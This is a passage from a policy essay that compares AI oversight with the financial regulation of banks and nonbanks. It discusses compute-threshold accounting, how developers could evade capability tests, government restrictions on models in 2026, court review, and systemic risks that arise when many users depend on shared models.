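A leading AI company is less likely than a bank to limit its growth to stay below a threshold, because it would fall behind its competitors. Disputes are more likely to be about what counts toward the threshold.

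Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for the final training run, 2 × 10^25 to generate artificial training data with an older model, and 2 × 10^25 on restarts and abandoned versions. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 is above the American threshold, but the final run alone is well below it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that leaving out abandoned versions and repeated work would let developers hide substantial parts of what they do. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise harder cases, such as whether the compute used to train an AI system should count towards models built with a more efficient design that the system discovered. States could also answer these questions differently, so a model might be covered in one state and exempt in another.

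Averaging size over the year works well against banks that shrink their balance sheets briefly at the end of December, but it would not help with AI compute thresholds, because developers cannot undo computation they have already used. Regulators therefore need clear rules for counting computation more than they need frequent measurements.

A developer could also evade a spending threshold by splitting its research among several companies. Banking law already addresses this problem by treating companies under common control as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such rules to work even better in AI, because only a handful of firms are at the frontier and any attempt at evasion would be easy to notice.

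Under a capability threshold, a developer can avoid learning that its model has a dangerous skill by not testing for it. A bank cannot avoid knowing its total assets in this way, because it has to publish accounts. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that making the law's coverage depend on such discoveries would discourage developers from testing. The compute filter helps because, if every developer above a certain amount of compute has to run the tests, none of them can avoid coverage by not testing.

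Developers could also choose favourable tests, and bank regulators have a useful remedy for a similar problem. Large banks may use their own models to estimate how risky their assets are, and some produced suspiciously low figures. The Basel Committee now sets a floor at 72.5 percent of the figure from a standard formula. If the formula gives €100 billion of risk-weighted assets and the bank's own model gives €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion.

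Mehta would apply the same idea to AI by having developers publish both their own score and a standard one. Developers already produce scores that outsiders cannot easily compare. Anthropic calculated its capabilities index from a different selection of tests than Epoch AI, the research group behind the public version, and said the results were not directly comparable. Outsiders would need the standard figure to check whether Anthropic chose tests that made it look safer, though the difference does not suggest that it did.

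### Published tests and the duty to count costs

The Council lost to MetLife largely because it had departed from its own published guidance. A regulator might conclude that it should publish less, but the US government's actions in 2026 showed what can happen when there is little published guidance. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable its new models, and OpenAI changed its latest model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the government's actions excessive, according to Claims Journal (2026). The government lifted the restrictions after informal negotiations, as Thomas describes.

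Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, complained in August that the administration was preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". Without published criteria, other developers cannot tell what they would have to change, and courts have no stated commitment to enforce against the government. The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure and access to the courts whenever the government restricts a model.

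The MetLife case suggests that an AI regulator should publish its test but promise only what it can do. If nobody can reliably estimate the probability that a model will help cause a catastrophe, the regulator should not commit to estimating it. It could instead promise to test for specific capabilities, explain how someone might use them to cause harm, and say which safeguards would be enough.

Court review would have to be much faster for AI than it was for finance. Judge Collyer ruled 15 months after the Council designated MetLife, and the company was still selling the same kinds of insurance. After 15 months a restricted AI model would probably be obsolete, so its developer could win the case and gain almost nothing.

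Estimating costs would be somewhat easier for an AI regulator than for the Council, which had to decide before the Federal Reserve had written any rules for MetLife. An AI regulator could often name the safeguard when it made its decision, such as refusing advanced hacking requests, and the developer could estimate the sales it would lose. Benefits would be harder to estimate than in finance, which has a long record of crises. Under a rule that benefits must exceed costs, this uncertainty would usually favour release, just as it favours leaving a nonbank undesignated.

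A new administration can also rewrite a published test. Mehta cites the Council's reversals as evidence that even mature designation systems depend on politics. Thomas calls committees like the Council "cumbersome" and argues that no federal agency can now be truly independent, because the President can remove its leaders at will. He would rely instead on the industry body's board, whose members the President could not dismiss. Independent members of the board would outnumber the industry's by two or three. This might provide more continuity than the Council has had, but only if those members stay independent of the companies they regulate. In July 2026 the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Bessent, who chairs the Council, had helped to develop.

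### When the danger is a system that works

The Council designated all four companies based on what would happen if they failed, but many of the worst AI risks do not involve a failure. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the model has done what its user asked and the developer may be in excellent financial health, so extra capital would not help.

The closest match to AI in the Dodd-Frank Act is the activities ground for designation, which does not depend on a company failing. The Financial Stability Oversight Council has never used this ground, so AI regulators have little experience from finance to draw on where they most need it.

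Other AI risks do resemble those in a financial crisis. If hospitals, banks and power companies all depend on one model, a fault in it could disrupt them all at once. Developers may also share cloud providers, software tools or underlying models. Mehta points out that a trick for getting around one developer's safeguards may work on similar systems elsewhere. This resembles 2008, when trouble at one money market fund exposed a weakness that many others shared. Regulators who supervise each developer separately could easily miss such links. Monitoring these links is probably the part of financial regulation that carries over best.

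AI regulators would have no equivalent of the Federal Reserve's emergency loan to AIG. If a dangerous model spreads, no one can reverse the damage by supplying money or any other resource, so precautions matter more.

The number of precautions needed depends on whether the developer can withdraw the model. Anthropic could disable its models in June because they ran on computers it controlled. A developer that mistakenly delays an open-weight model loses some time, but it cannot undo a mistaken release. Regulators therefore have good reason to demand stronger evidence of safety before a developer publishes a model's weights than before it offers the same model as an online service. Financial regulators have rarely had to make this distinction, because the Council can designate a company again if it was wrong to remove the designation.

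For models that are already public, Thomas would put the duties on the companies that deploy them. These companies could use only models on an official register, and would have to attest that they had not weakened the safeguards. This is close to activities-based regulation, because the same rule covers everyone who deploys such a model. It would work for a hospital or a bank, which has a reputation and a licence to lose, but would do little about a criminal with a downloaded copy. To protect against such criminals, Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.
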